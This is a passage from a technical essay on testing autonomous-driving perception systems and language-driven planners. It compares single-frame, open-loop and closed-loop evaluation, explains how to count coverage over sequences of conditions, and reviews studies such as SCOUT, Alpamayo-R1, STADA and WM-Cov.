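A worse score does not prove that the new images are good tests, since any network fails on a black rectangle. The 98.3% is especially suspect because images built to trigger rare neuron patterns need not resemble anything a camera would record, a problem Harel-Canada and colleagues had warned about. Sahu and Carlan accept that engineers must check whether an artificial input could occur within the ODD. Their snow and fog were also artificial, so the results are a reason to photograph real stop signs in winter, but they do not measure how the network would perform in those conditions.

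The sets also need separate reports, because a pooled score would depend on the mix of images, as it did with Wiesbrock's cats and dogs. Pairs of images that differ only in noise or background measure how much the result changes within a cell, where the described conditions stay the same.

Sahu and Carlan add a monitor that runs in the vehicle and flags unfamiliar neuron patterns, as a safeguard for conditions that no set contains. Among the snowy images that the monitor let through, the network missed only 7.9% of stop signs. The monitor helped much less against adversarial noise, where false stop signs fell from 25.8% to about 22.5%. Its usefulness depends on how many images it rejects, because a car that rejects its camera images whenever it snows has in effect a smaller ODD.

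### Labelling 90,000 scenes cheaply

Keeping several test sets requires knowing what is in them, and people are slow at labelling. Yildiz, Thornton and colleagues (2025) say in *SCOUT* that a person takes 10 to 15 minutes to label one short driving scene. At that rate, labelling the 90,000 scenes in their study, which came from a fleet run by the robotics company Nuro, would take at least 15,000 hours.

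The labels record which of 68 types of traffic conflict occur in a scene, such as another vehicle turning across the car's path. The types come from a large American study of human driving. The team fine-tuned a vision-language model on 8,000 labelled scenes and had it label 80,000 more. They then used its labels to train SCOUT, a much smaller network that reads the features the car's perception system has already computed.

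| Method | Time per scene | Memory | Accuracy (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 10–15 min | – | – |
| Vision-language model | 69.4 s | 42.7 GB | 0.84 |
| SCOUT | 7.3 s | 1.6 GB | 0.80 |

F1 combines two rates. On average, about 82% of the conflicts SCOUT reports are real, and it finds about 79% of the conflicts that occur. An automated tool, rather than people, produced most of the reference labels, so the true accuracy could be higher or lower.

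Errors of this size hardly affect a coverage figure for common conflicts, but they matter a great deal for rare ones, because a cell that appears to hold three scenes may hold none. It would be sensible to let SCOUT sort the whole collection and have people check the scenes in the cells with the fewest. Checking a hundred scenes would take about 20 hours.

SCOUT is fast because it uses features from the car's own perception system as input, but this also creates a risk. If that system overlooks a cyclist, the features may contain little trace of one, and SCOUT may then miss the conflict in just the scenes where perception failed. Labels from the raw video would not have this weakness.

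A SCOUT label also records only that a conflict took place. In one of the team's examples, a motorcyclist runs a red light and both vehicles stop in time. Every car in the fleet had a safety driver, and the scene would get the same label whether the software or the driver had braked.

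## Is testing on single frames enough for a language-driven planner?

Many tests use single images, which suits a detector that draws boxes around pedestrians. A language-driven planner decides where the car goes next, so a tester also has to ask whether one frame contains everything the planner uses and whether a series of acceptable outputs leads to safe driving. For example, a single image doesn't show whether a car and a motorcyclist stopped in time, and even a recording may not show who braked.

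### A planner that sees only the present

If a planner's output depends only on the current frame, a single-frame test supplies the whole input, and the tester can judge the output for that moment. But the output also moves the car, which changes the next frame.

A car that drives at 50 km/h and heads 1° away from the direction of its lane weaves by about 12 cm if the error switches between left and right every half second. If the error is always to the left, the car is a metre off course after about four seconds. A tester who averages the size of the error over single frames gets 1° in both cases.

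In *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models*, Codevilla, López and colleagues (2018) trained 45 networks to steer a simulated car using the current camera image, the car's speed and a command such as "left". The networks had no memory of earlier frames. They compared each network's average squared steering error on recorded images with the share of 25 trips it completed in a simulated town that was not in its training data.

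Among the better half of the networks, the correlation between error on recordings and driving success had a strength of only 0.39, so the error accounted for about 15% of the variation in success. Two networks had similar errors, but one completed most of its trips while the other crashed on every trip, typically because it turned at the wrong time or in the wrong direction. The network that crashed had made a large but brief steering error in a turn, which is hard to notice in an average.

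Changing the test images raised the correlation to 0.54 with recordings that included deliberate steering errors, and to 0.77 with images from two extra cameras facing 30° to either side. Such images resemble the view from a car that has begun to leave its path, which a planner must handle after any mistake it makes. Changing the formula helped less. Two measures that ignore small errors reached about 0.65, and adding up errors over successive frames, which should reveal a steady drift, brought no improvement.

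A tester can therefore strengthen a single-frame test by including views from positions that a good driver would avoid. Even a correlation of 0.77 leaves about 40% of the variation in success unexplained, and these networks had much simpler inputs than today's planners.

### What current planners take in

*Alpamayo-R1* (2025) describes a planner from the chip maker NVIDIA that receives images from several cameras at several moments, the car's recent motion and, optionally, a route instruction in words. It first writes a short explanation, for example that the car should stop because of a stop sign, and then produces a trajectory for about the next six seconds. The whole sequence is

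[images, own motion, reasoning, trajectory]

where each item depends on all the items before it. The written reasoning is therefore one of the inputs to the trajectory.

The inputs vary with the planner and with who runs it. *Beyond Waypoint Regression* (2026) gives Alpamayo 1.5 images from one camera and the command "Turn left", "Go straight" or "Turn right". *CausalDriveBench* (2026), a test of causal reasoning, gives the same planner images from four cameras. *Think Densely, Act Sparsely* (2026) and *LightEMMA* (2025) describe other planners.

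| Source | Planner | Images | The car's own motion |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Beyond Waypoint Regression* | Alpamayo 1.5 | 4 frames from one front camera | 16 states over 1.6 s |
| *CausalDriveBench* | Alpamayo 1.5 | 4 cameras at 4 moments over 1.5 s | Past positions and orientations |
| *Think Densely, Act Sparsely* | Its own | 3 views: front-left, front and front-right | Last three movements and the steering angle |
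| *LightEMMA* | General vision-language models | 1 current front image | 6 pairs of speed and curvature over 3 s |

None of these planners works from a photograph alone. Even in *LightEMMA*, which uses one image, the input includes three seconds of motion.

A single frame can also have several right answers, depending on what happened in the preceding seconds. In an example from *Alpamayo-R1*, the car waits at a junction where every road has a stop sign, and gives way to vehicles that entered before it. An image of three cars at their stop lines doesn't show who arrived first, so Salay and colleagues' function *T*, which returns the true answer for every input, has no single value for that image.

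A tester with only one photograph still has to fill the planner's other inputs. If the tester copies the photograph into all four image slots, the images show no movement, while the motion history of a car travelling at 50 km/h shows that it has just covered 22 m. This combination doesn't occur in real driving, so the planner's response to it, good or bad, is weak evidence of how it would drive. It is better to take the images and motion history from the same recorded or simulated drive, but the test then covers a short sequence rather than a single frame.

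One argument against this is that *LightEMMA* reports negligible gains from extra past frames, which add considerable computing time. But that result is an average, and memory can help in particular situations even when the average barely changes. When Codevilla and colleagues analysed videos from real dashboard cameras, a network without memory predicted the driver's action correctly in 78% of all frames, compared with 82–83% for two networks with memory. In turns, its accuracy was 32%, compared with 49–51% for the others. Some of the gap in turns may come from other differences between the networks, but it is much larger than the overall gap.

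### Ten misses in a row

Time also matters for perception. Suppose a detector misses pedestrians in 2% of frames, and harm follows if it misses the same pedestrian ten times in a row. At ten frames per second, ten frames last one second, during which a car at 50 km/h travels 14 m.

If the misses are independent of one another, the probability that a given run of ten frames contains only misses is

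0.02¹⁰ ≈ 10⁻¹⁷

Now suppose that a tenth of the misses come from a cause that persists, such as reflective strips on the pedestrian's clothing. In 0.2% of encounters, the detector misses the pedestrian in every frame, and the remaining misses are still independent. The probability of ten misses in a row is then about

0.1 × 0.02 = 0.002

or one encounter in 500. That is about 200 trillion times as high.

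Per-frame recall, the share of pedestrians the detector finds, is 98% in both cases. A test set with one image from each of 10,000 encounters would contain about 200 misses either way. Yet the detector with the persistent cause would cause harm in about 20 of those encounters, and the other would almost certainly cause none. Assuming independent misses is also less realistic, because consecutive frames show nearly the same scene.

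Testers could not tell the two detectors apart by adding more single images unless they sorted the images by condition. If they recorded clothing, they would notice that the misses clustered on people with reflective strips. Otherwise, they would need sequences. Ten consecutive frames from each of about 1,500 encounters would give them a 95% chance of recording at least one complete run of misses.

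The length of the sequence matters too. SMIRK's detector was meant to miss no more than once in a run of five images, in 99% of runs. The detector with independent misses would achieve 99.6% and the dangerous one 99.5%, so both would pass. Hoss and colleagues note that a draft of the safety standard UL 4600 required manufacturers to support their perception claims with at least the rates of missed and falsely detected objects. The miss rate is useful, but it is the same for these two detectors.

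### Do scores on recordings predict driving?

An open-loop test on a whole recording gives the planner past frames and motion history, but not the consequences of its own decisions.

*Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving* (Aich, Kulkarni and Ohn-Bar, 2025) repeated the earlier comparison with 82 versions of a more modern driving network, some of which used lidar as well as a camera. The simulated routes averaged 1.5 km and included more complex traffic. The driving score for each route was the share completed multiplied by a penalty for collisions and other infractions. The two measures with correlations of about 0.65 in the 2018 study now had correlations of only 0.22 and 0.56, although these were with the driving score rather than the share of completed trips.

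Aich and colleagues give several reasons for the weak link. Most recorded driving is uneventful, so an average is a poor measure of how a planner handles emergencies. Merging left can also produce the same distance error as merging right, even when there is a car in the left lane. Finally, small errors compound in closed-loop driving.

Their own measure gives more weight to errors in frames where the network is uncertain. To estimate the uncertainty, they switch off random parts of the network several times and see how much the output varies. The measure reached a correlation of 0.69, compared with 0.61 for the best earlier one. The team also optimised the measure's weights, an advantage that fixed formulas don't have.

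NAVSIM, a widely used benchmark, falls between single-frame and closed-loop testing. It simulates a short stretch of driving from each recorded moment and scores collisions, progress and comfort, but the other road users don't react to the car. Earlier work found that these scores matched closed-loop driving performance better than plain distance errors did. But in Aich and colleagues' simulator, NAVSIM's score predicted driving performance less well than their own measure did. They suspect this is because of NAVSIM's assumptions about other road users.

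Neither of these studies tested a language-driven planner. NVIDIA's team tested one, Alpamayo-R1, on recordings and in simulation, and compared it with a version that produces trajectories without written reasoning. On difficult recorded scenes, the average distance from the human driver's path was 0.87 m with reasoning and 0.99 m without. In 75 simulated scenes of 20 seconds each, the car left the drivable area in 11% of scenes with reasoning and 17% without. In this case, the same planner did better on the recordings and in simulation.

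The figures on recordings overstate the planner's performance because they use only the closest of six proposed trajectories. A car can follow only one, and according to *Beyond Waypoint Regression*, the released Alpamayo 1.5 provides no score for ranking its proposals. In simulation, close encounters with other road users fell from 4% to 3% of scenes, a smaller change than the stated uncertainty of two to three percentage points. The other road users repeated their recorded movements whatever the car did. The team also excluded events more than 4 m from the recorded path to limit the effect of errors in the simulated images, which could have removed some of the worst mistakes.

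### Does the planner use the image?

A planner can score well on recorded data while using little information about the road. Aich and colleagues cite a finding by Li and colleagues that a simple model without vision could compete on a leaderboard based on such data.

In *Does Visual Information Play a Decisive Role in Vision-Language-Action Model Driving Behavior?*, He, Lu and colleagues (2026) looked for the same weakness in Impromptu-VLA, a language-driven planner with 3 billion parameters. Its input is one front image and a text prompt with the car's state and its motion over the past three seconds. They removed or degraded the image and left the text unchanged. They then measured the planner's error on recordings and its driving score in a simulator, where a higher score means safer driving.

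| Image | Error on recordings | Safety score in simulation | Scenarios with a collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.311 m | 1.555 | 76.6% |
| Removed | 0.333 m | 1.328 | 79.3% |
| Resolution reduced by 90% | 0.319 m | 1.066 | 85.0% |
| Encoded image shuffled in large blocks | 0.325 m | 1.680 | 73.1% |

Removing the image raised the planner's error on recordings by 7%, or about 2 cm. This is plausible because in most ordinary driving the next three seconds closely resemble the last three, so the text is almost enough to predict them. In one simulated scenario, a stationary vehicle was in the car's path. The planner slowed down when it had the image, but without it stayed close to the path the human driver had taken in the original recording.

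The simulator results are less clear than that example. The planner had collisions in more than three-quarters of the scenarios even with a normal image. Reducing the resolution did more harm than removing the image, and shuffling it in large blocks raised the safety score by 8%. He and colleagues suggest that the shuffled image may have made the planner more cautious. The study is good evidence that a score on recordings can hide a failure to use the camera, but it doesn't show how common the problem is because it tested only one planner.

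Testers can check with little effort whether a planner is responding to the relevant object by running the same test with and without it. If the planner brakes when a pedestrian is in the image and still brakes when the pedestrian is missing from an otherwise identical image, the first result is no evidence that it detected the pedestrian.

### Does the stated reasoning match the trajectory?

A language-driven planner has two outputs to judge, and they can contradict each other. According to *Alpamayo-R1*, learning from examples of reasoning and driving does not force the two to agree, and the text may mention causes that are not in the scene. NVIDIA's team therefore trained the planner further with a reward for consistency:

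1. A program translates the trajectory into simple actions, such as "gentle decelerate" or "steer left".
2. The program extracts the intended behaviour from the written reasoning.
3. The planner receives a reward of 1 if the two match in both speed and steering. Otherwise, or if the program can't interpret the text, it receives 0.

The team reports that consistency improved by 37%. But an action can be consistent with an intention and still be unsafe. For example, gentle braking is consistent with an intention to slow down for a pedestrian, but a car that brakes at 1 m/s² from 50 km/h needs 96 m to stop.

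A match also doesn't prove that the reasoning led to the trajectory. *Latency Analysis and Optimization of Alpamayo 1 via Efficient Trajectory Generation* (2026) describes the trajectory as correctly reflecting the reasoning. But according to *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (2026), the component that generates the trajectory draws on everything the language model has processed, including the images, the motion history and the prompt. The car might therefore brake because of the image alone. A tester could check this by changing only the reasoning and seeing whether the trajectory changes.

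Judging the reasoning is difficult too. During training, a second model graded Alpamayo-R1's text from 0 to 5 by comparing it with a reference explanation, and the average score rose from 3.1 to 4.5. The grader received only the last images of the two-second history. If the text mentioned that a cyclist was slowing down, the grader couldn't check this from the images and had to rely on the reference.

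A test should judge the planner's trajectory and its explanation separately. Suppose the planner stops in front of a pedestrian but explains that the traffic light is red, when it is green. The trajectory is safe this time, but the explanation suggests that the planner may have missed the pedestrian. If the explanation is right and the trajectory is unsafe, the car still follows the trajectory. The trajectory should therefore decide whether the planner passes, while the explanation can help engineers find the cause of a failure. *CausalDriveBench* includes questions about which visible objects affect the car's driving, and other tasks that measure the trajectory's error, including in altered versions of the situation.

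### Where single frames work well

Single-frame tests take few resources to run, and a tester who generates the images can control everything in them. Sorokin and Friedl (2026), in *Search-based Testing of Vision Language Models for In-Car Scene Understanding*, used these advantages to test systems that describe the inside of a car. Their tool, ISU-Test, generates an image from a list of features, such as whether the driver wears a seat belt or which way a baby seat faces, and then queries a vision-language model about those features. The list also serves as the test oracle, so nobody has to label the images.

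The tool keeps the images that caused the most errors, changes or recombines their features, and favours images that differ from earlier ones. The table compares this search with random testing on two commercial models and two prototypes from BMW. The last two columns count only tests with a weighted score of 80% or less. To score that low, a model must give at least two wrong answers about features such as seat belts, phones and child seats, or a larger number about minor features.

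| System | Any error, search | Any error, random | Score of 80% or less, search | Score of 80% or less, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Chat | 88.2% | 71.7% | 10.5% | 1.8% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 60.0% | 38.2% | 15.2% | 1.5% |
| BMW prototype | 66.5% | 37.2% | 20.8% | 5.7% |
| BMW prototype, lighter version | 61.7% | 30.0% | 14.2% | 2.3% |

The search found more failures in every case. The paper's headline tenfold increase comes from Gemini's results in the last two columns, but if any error counts as a failure, Gemini's increase is about 1.6-fold. Random testing also found nearly all the same groups of failures in this question-answering task, so the search mostly produced more examples of each.

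Each answer concerns one feature, so engineers know where to look when an answer is wrong. Gemini and both BMW prototypes most often got the direction of the baby seat wrong, while GPT-5-Chat most often mistook a happy driver for a serious one. A crash in a closed-loop test is harder to trace because the cause could be the car's perception, planning or control.

Hoss and colleagues report a similar argument from NHTSA for testing a vehicle's perception separately. Such a test can show how far away the vehicle detects an obstacle and whether it correctly identifies the obstacle's type, position and size. The vehicle's path alone may not reveal any of this.

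To check the artificial images, the BMW team recreated 53 scenes in a real car, with a doll as the baby. For 89% of the features, the lighter prototype was either right about both the artificial and the real image or wrong about both. That figure includes features it got right both times, so it doesn't mean that 89% of the failures would also occur in a real car.

Sorokin and Friedl leave tests over time and with several camera views to future work. Cabin monitoring needs them because a driver whose eyes are closed in one image may be asleep or just blinking.

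### Which claims can single-frame tests support?

Testing on single frames is not enough to show that a language-driven planner drives safely. It can support claims about what the system recognises at one moment, as long as the images represent the stated conditions and the planner's other inputs are realistic. It can also disprove broader claims. For example, one clear miss refutes the claim that a detector always finds pedestrians wearing reflective strips, although a hundred successes would not prove it.

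| Claim | Are single frames enough? | What the claim needs |
|---|---|---|
| The detector finds at least 98% of pedestrians per frame in a stated condition | Yes | Representative images of that condition |
| The planner brakes because of the pedestrian in the image | Partly | The same input without the pedestrian, including any past frames |
| The detector never misses a pedestrian for a whole second | No | Consecutive frames from many encounters |
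| The planner gives way in the right order at a junction | No | Past frames and the car's own motion |
| The written reasoning affects the trajectory | No, if the planner needs past frames | The same full input with altered reasoning |
| The car recovers from its own steering errors | No | Closed-loop tests |

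## How does video input change what has to be covered?

The right response to a pedestrian 20 m ahead can depend on what happened in the preceding seconds, so coverage of video has to count sequences of conditions as well as single cells.

### From a million cells to 92 billion sequences

Most of the ten four-valued factors, such as road type and weather, hardly change over a few seconds. Suppose that only the nearest road user's distance, relative motion and occlusion vary, and that a tester records them at five moments.

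The seven fixed factors have 4⁷ = 16,384 combinations. Each varying factor has 4⁵ = 1,024 possible sequences of values, so the three together have 4¹⁵. The total is

4⁷ × 4¹⁵ = 2⁴⁴ ≈ 1.8 × 10¹³ sequences

Many of these sequences can't happen. For example, a pedestrian can't be over 80 m away at one moment and under 10 m away at the next. In a stricter count, each varying factor can only keep its value or move to a neighbouring one at each step. The table shows how many allowed sequences end in each value. Each entry is the sum of the entries in the row above for the same value and its neighbours.

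| Moments | Ending in value 1 | Value 2 | Value 3 | Value 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 10 |
| 3 | 5 | 8 | 8 | 5 | 26 |
| 4 | 13 | 21 | 21 | 13 | 68 |
| 5 | 34 | 55 | 55 | 34 | 178 |

Each factor now has 178 sequences instead of 1,024. Three factors together have 178³ = 5,639,752 combinations of sequences, and multiplying by 16,384 gives about 9.2 × 10¹⁰. That is 190 times fewer than before, but still about 88,000 times the 1,048,576 cells that describe a single moment. Each additional moment multiplies the count by about 18.

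The neighbour rule is arbitrary for relative motion, because "crossing" and "moving away" have no natural order. A more realistic rule lets the motion change freely but requires the distance to agree with it. An approaching road user can't get further away, one that is moving away can't get nearer, one that keeps its distance does neither, and a crossing one may do any of these. This gives about 1.2 × 10¹¹ sequences, so the choice of rule makes little difference to the total.

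The time step makes a large difference to safety when objects are occluded. The neighbour rule does not allow occlusion to go from "almost complete" to "none" between one moment and the next. But a child running at 3 m/s moves 30 cm past the edge of a parked van in a tenth of a second. If the five moments are half a second apart, the rule excludes the case of a child running into the road, which is one of the main reasons for testing occlusion. The same thing can happen with distance. A car closing at more than 72 km/h covers over 20 m in a second, so with moments a second apart it can skip the 10–30 m band. A tester therefore has to choose the time step before deciding which changes are impossible.

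### Order, timing and memory

The order and speed of inputs can decide whether a fault appears. Kuhn, Raunak and Kacker (2023), in *Ordered t-way Combinations for Testing State-based Systems*, cite the Therac-25, a radiation machine that gave six patients massive overdoses between 1985 and 1987, killing three. One of its faults appeared when the operator selected X-rays by mistake, went back to change the setting to electrons, and started the beam within eight seconds. The machine then delivered a high-energy X-ray beam. The same entries made slowly did not trigger the fault, so a list of the entries tested would not show whether the tests covered the dangerous case.

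Duration matters in a similar way on the road. A car at 50 km/h travels 1.4 m while a lorry hides a cyclist for a tenth of a second, and 28 m if the lorry hides the cyclist for two seconds.

The frame rate affects what a coverage tool records. *STADA* (Saha, Woodlief and colleagues, 2026) describes simulated tests generated from traffic rules, including one about two vehicles that reach a junction together. The condition for this rule first required both vehicles to be outside the junction in one frame and inside it in the next. At 20 frames per second, no test met this condition. When the team allowed both vehicles to be inside in any later frame, their method met the condition with both driving systems they tried. The shortest gaps were three frames (0.15 s) with one system and eight frames (0.40 s) with the other. If the team had recorded only every eighth frame, the same runs could have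 met the original condition. Two manufacturers that record at different frame rates could therefore report different coverage for identical traffic.

Images may also reach the planner late. With a delay of 0.2 s, a car at 50 km/h travels 2.8 m before the planner receives the image. Replaying a recording with perfectly regular frames covers neither this delay nor missing frames.

Video tests also have to cover objects that disappear and return. In the *CausalDriveBench* tests, the planner Alpamayo 1.5 received images spanning 1.5 seconds. If a pedestrian walks behind a van and comes out one second later, at least one older image may still show them. If they come out after two seconds, no older image shows them, and the planner has to treat them as new. Testers should cover both cases, supplying at least as much history as the planner uses. Some systems also carry information from frame to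 frame, such as a list of tracked objects. In these systems, an event well before the latest images can still affect the output, much as the previous advisory could in the DLR study.

In a closed-loop test, the tester also controls only part of the sequence. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) defines a test case as the car's initial state plus a sequence of states for the other moving objects. The car's later states are its response, so distance and relative motion depend partly on what the car does. If the car brakes early, the pedestrian never comes within 10 m, even if the tester planned a closer approach. A coverage figure for closed-loop tests should therefore count the sequences that occurred rather than those in the test plan.

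### Scenario categories and their parameters

The most common way to make sequences countable is to sort them into categories and describe each category with a few numbers. Without categories, even one car following another takes many numbers to describe. *Towards Full-Scenario Safety Evaluation of Automated Vehicles* (2025) represents each moment by the two cars' speeds and the gap between them, and obtains a space of 3 + *T* dimensions for *T* time steps. A ten-second sequence at ten steps per second would need 103 numbers.

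The category "the car ahead brakes steadily to a stop" can be described with only five numbers: the two initial speeds, the gap, the time at which braking starts and the deceleration. With ten values for each, there are 100,000 combinations. But this description leaves out every other way of braking. In ordinary speech, the category includes a driver who brakes, lets go of the pedal and brakes again, but no setting of the five numbers produces that behaviour.

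Testers also measure how many categories they have reached. *Generating Safety-Critical Driving Scenarios from Role-Typed Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026) uses NHTSA's list of 37 types of pre-crash situation because it gives each type's share of crashes. The method produced valid scenarios for 11 types. That is 69% of the 16 types that the available maps and recordings could express, 48% of the 23 that involve another road user and suit the method, and 30% of the full list. The 11 types account for 46.9% of crashes.

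The weighted figure is the most informative of these, but its weights come from the agency's crash statistics. A planner could fail in a situation that human drivers find easy, and that type could have almost no weight. A type also counts as covered after one valid scenario, so a scenario with one pedestrian crossing in clear view can count as covering every pedestrian crossing.

### States, transitions and traffic rules

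Another approach describes traffic as a set of states and counts the changes between them. Under the neighbour rule, a factor with four values has ten possible transitions, four of which leave the value unchanged. Three five-moment sequences cover them all:

- 1, 1, 2, 2, 3
- 3, 3, 4, 4, 3
- 3, 2, 1, 1, 1

Transition coverage is then 100%, although the tests include only three of the 178 sequences. The measure ignores everything before the latest change. If the numbers stand for distance, a pedestrian stepping back from the car counts the same whether or not they were approaching it just before. For a planner that receives four frames, a better target is every run of four moments. There are 68 of these for one factor and 68³ = 314,432 for the three varying factors together, before including the other seven.

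*SafePlanner* (2026) applies the idea to Baidu's Apollo driving system. It treats a scenario as a series of scenes, extracts a table of possible scene transitions from Apollo, and aims to test each transition. The tests can't reproduce some transitions because Apollo's maps differ from the simulator's.

*Modeling Language for Scenario Development of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) uses diagrams with boxes for positions and arrows for transitions between them. Diagrams for four cars, with 22 boxes and 15 to 19 transitions, represent between 195 and 169,560 scenarios, depending on the constraints. The paper suggests covering every box, every transition or every combination of *n* boxes, but does not establish which works best. Some of its constraints are questionable. For example, one stops the tested car from moving into the right lane when another car is at the collision point, which reduces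 the number of scenarios by assuming the behaviour that a test should check.

STADA takes its states from the law. Each rule has a precondition, such as "the car is behind a bicycle at a safe distance and is later in front of it", and a requirement that applies once the precondition holds. The tool works out the different ways to satisfy the precondition, then places the vehicles and steers the traffic to produce each one. For example, a car follows another too closely if it is behind the other car, in the same lane and too near. Seven combinations make at least one of these three conditions false, and four of them are physically possible. In three of those four, changing one condition would mean the car is following too closely. Saha and colleagues measure these single changes separately, by analogy with MC/DC in ordinary software.

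In 80 simulations based on Virginia's driving laws, STADA covered 12 of 15 feasible configurations with each of two driving networks. Random placement covered two or three, or five with ten times as many vehicles. STADA needed 10 to 12 simulations to cover more than five.

Closed-loop coverage depends on how the car drives. One of the missing configurations required the car to overtake through the opposing lane, and neither network did so, even when given a route that led there. An assessor who sees such a gap needs to know whether the manufacturer failed to test overtaking or the car never overtakes. The comparison also counted situations reached rather than failures found, and every simulation was set at noon in clear weather on one map.

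### Covering the order of events

Kuhn and others at NIST developed a way to cover orders of events without running every possible order of the full set. *Combinatorial Methods for Event Sequence Testing* (Kuhn, Higdon and colleagues, 2012) defines a sequence covering array as a set of tests that together include every possible order of any *t* events. Each test contains every event once, and other events may come between the *t* events.

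Suppose a car approaches a junction and four things can happen: the car ahead brakes, a pedestrian steps off the kerb, a cyclist disappears behind a van and the traffic light turns amber. These events can occur in 24 orders, but six tests are enough to cover every order of any three of them.

| Test | Order of events |
|---|---|
| 1 | A, B, D, C |
| 2 | A, C, D, B |
| 3 | B, C, D, A |
| 4 | C, B, A, D |
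| 5 | D, B, A, C |
| 6 | D, C, A, B |

Two tests, one running the events in any order and the other in reverse, always cover both orders of every pair. Ten events have 3,628,800 orders, but 14 tests cover every order of any three events and 72 cover every order of any four. The number of tests grows with the logarithm of the number of events, as it does for ordinary covering arrays, so the savings increase as events are added.

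The evidence that testing event sequences finds faults comes from older kinds of system. NIST's *Testing Event Sequences* states that in failure reports involving sequences, the critical condition was generally whether one event had happened at some point before another. Kuhn and colleagues applied a three-event array to a confidential system in which people connect several devices to a laptop, and found errors that orders of two events could not explain. They did not publish the number of errors, and connecting devices by hand is very different from driving.

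The method records the order of events but not their timing, so a pedestrian who steps out half a second after the car ahead brakes counts the same as one who steps out five seconds after. *Generalized Coverage Criteria for Combinatorial Sequence Testing* (2022) points out that asking only for A followed by B also implicitly treats every arrangement of the events before, between and after them as equivalent. And because each event occurs only once, the basic array can't include a cyclist who disappears twice. *Towards Unified Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2016) describes a variant in which events can repeat or be absent, which suits traffic better.

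Kuhn and colleagues (2023) extended the idea from events to combinations of values. They proved that a series of tests covers every order of *s* combinations exactly when it contains *s* covering arrays one after another. For the three varying factors, a covering array of 16 moments can cover all 48 pairs of values, so two in a row, or 32 moments, cover every pair followed later by every pair.

If the second pair has to come immediately after the first, the construction by Kuhn and colleagues needs 16² + 1 = 257 moments. A sequence of four pairs needs 64 moments if gaps are allowed and 65,539 if they are not. The difference matters for a planner that sees only four frames, because two pairs 20 frames apart never appear together in its input. The construction also does not account for limits on which values can follow which, so it would put a pedestrian more than 80 m away in one frame and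 less than 10 m away in the next. Kuhn and colleagues named self-driving vehicles as an area for future experiments.

### Traffic scenes as graphs

Lists of factors and events work poorly when the number of road users keeps changing. *A Graph-based Framework for Coverage Analysis in Autonomous Driving* (Mühlenstädt and Bause, 2026) represents a scene as a graph instead. Each road user is a node with a type, position and speed. Edges connect road users within set distances of each other if one follows the other, they travel in neighbouring lanes, or they come from opposite directions. A program then searches each graph for 18 smaller patterns, such as a car with one vehicle ahead and another alongside.

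The team compared 17,000 scenes from Argoverse 2, a collection of real drives in six US cities, with 2,050 scenes from the CARLA simulator. The patterns gave an overall node coverage of 62%, so a good part of the traffic matched none of them. The comparison between the collections is more useful:

| Pattern | Real scenes | Simulated scenes |
|---|---|---|
| One vehicle following another | 31.8% | 42.3% |
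| Opposing traffic at a junction | 9.1% | 2.6% |
| Cut-out at a junction (a vehicle leaves the lane ahead) | 8.2% | 0.3% |
| Following and overtaking in the same scene | 15.2% | 1.8% |

A pattern can occur in both collections but be poorly covered in one of them. In scenes with a vehicle ahead and one alongside, for example, the simulation had very few neighbouring vehicles travelling at 12–15 m/s. These gaps shouldn't be attributed to CARLA, because the team's script generated the traffic largely at random, but the list shows which situations a simulation team should add.

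The main experiments use single time steps. The only information about the past is a flag for whether a road user has changed lanes since the previous step, so the framework discards most of what video adds. The nodes also hold no information about light, weather or whether the camera could see the road user. For future work, Mühlenstädt and Bause sketch a version in which each edge carries a time stamp. A cut-in would then appear as an edge that changes from "neighbour" to "leading". Road users who appear or disappear would leave gaps in the data that the program would have to fill.

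### When does generated video count as a test?

Recorded video can't respond to the car, and building simulated scenes by hand takes a lot of work. A learned world model, a network that generates what the car would see next depending on what the car does, can avoid both problems. But it can also generate a convincing scene other than the one the tester wanted, or a crash that could not happen.

Cui, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *WM-Cov*, propose rules for deciding which generated runs count. They distinguish the conditions the tester requested, those the run realized and those it realized validly. If the tester requests a pedestrian crossing on a rainy night and the model produces cars in daylight, the run doesn't count towards the rainy night. Every run also receives a label:

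- valid failure, valid dangerous event or valid safe run, all of which count as evidence;
- duplicate failure, which counts once when measuring variety;
- conditioning failure, in which the requested condition did not appear;
- artifact or invalid run, such as an emergency stop caused by a break in the map.

Coverage is the share of requested conditions that have valid evidence. Testing may stop when recent runs have added little coverage and revealed few new kinds of failure, the failure rate estimate is precise enough, artifacts are rare, and no required condition is missing. The tester sets all the thresholds.

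Cui and colleagues first tried this on 1,219 events from a traffic simulator. They labelled 230 as valid failures, 299 as valid dangerous events and 690 (57%) as artifacts. They then compared ways of selecting 100 events.

| Selection method | Coverage | Valid failures | Artifacts or invalid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 24% | 15 | 55 |
| Highest risk | 9% | 100 | 0 |
| Widest coverage | 24% | 17 | 58 |
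| WM-Cov | 23% | 99 | 0 |

Selecting for coverage alone did hardly better than chance, and 57% of the events it selected were worthless as evidence. WM-Cov's clean result is less impressive than it looks, because its formula subtracts points for artifact risk, which the team had already scored for every event. The labels also seem simple, since the 230 valid failures equal the number of collisions in the data and the other two groups add up to the number of hard-braking events. A harder test would include collisions that look real but are not. The 57% figure also comes from a conventional traffic simulator, so it doesn't measure how often generated video is invalid.

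The study used DriveArena, which generates camera images for a planner and updates the traffic as the planner drives. It requested 360 runs with two planners, six descriptions such as "night rain occlusion", and lengths of 5 and 7.5 seconds. Of these, 304 produced a full closed-loop record and 56 only a partial one. One planner completed all 90 of its short runs, while the other completed only 58 of its 90 long runs. In one group of long runs under cloudy skies, the second planner returned no response. Measuring coverage by the number of runs requested would count those runs as tests even though the planner never drove.

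Cui and colleagues did not validate the realism of the images and do not present the runs as evidence about the planners' safety. The experiment shows that the record-keeping works on a real generator, but a full record does not show that the 304 runs tested the planners in the conditions described.

The labels are the weakest part of the study. When the team checked a sample of 141, the labels agreed exactly in only 41% of cases. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.28. The team found no errors in identifying artifacts, and most disagreements concerned duplicates. But the stopping rule depends on how many new kinds of failure appear, so two assessors who disagree about duplicates could stop at very different points. The team checked its own labels, so an independent audit would be more convincing.

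### What the generator never shows

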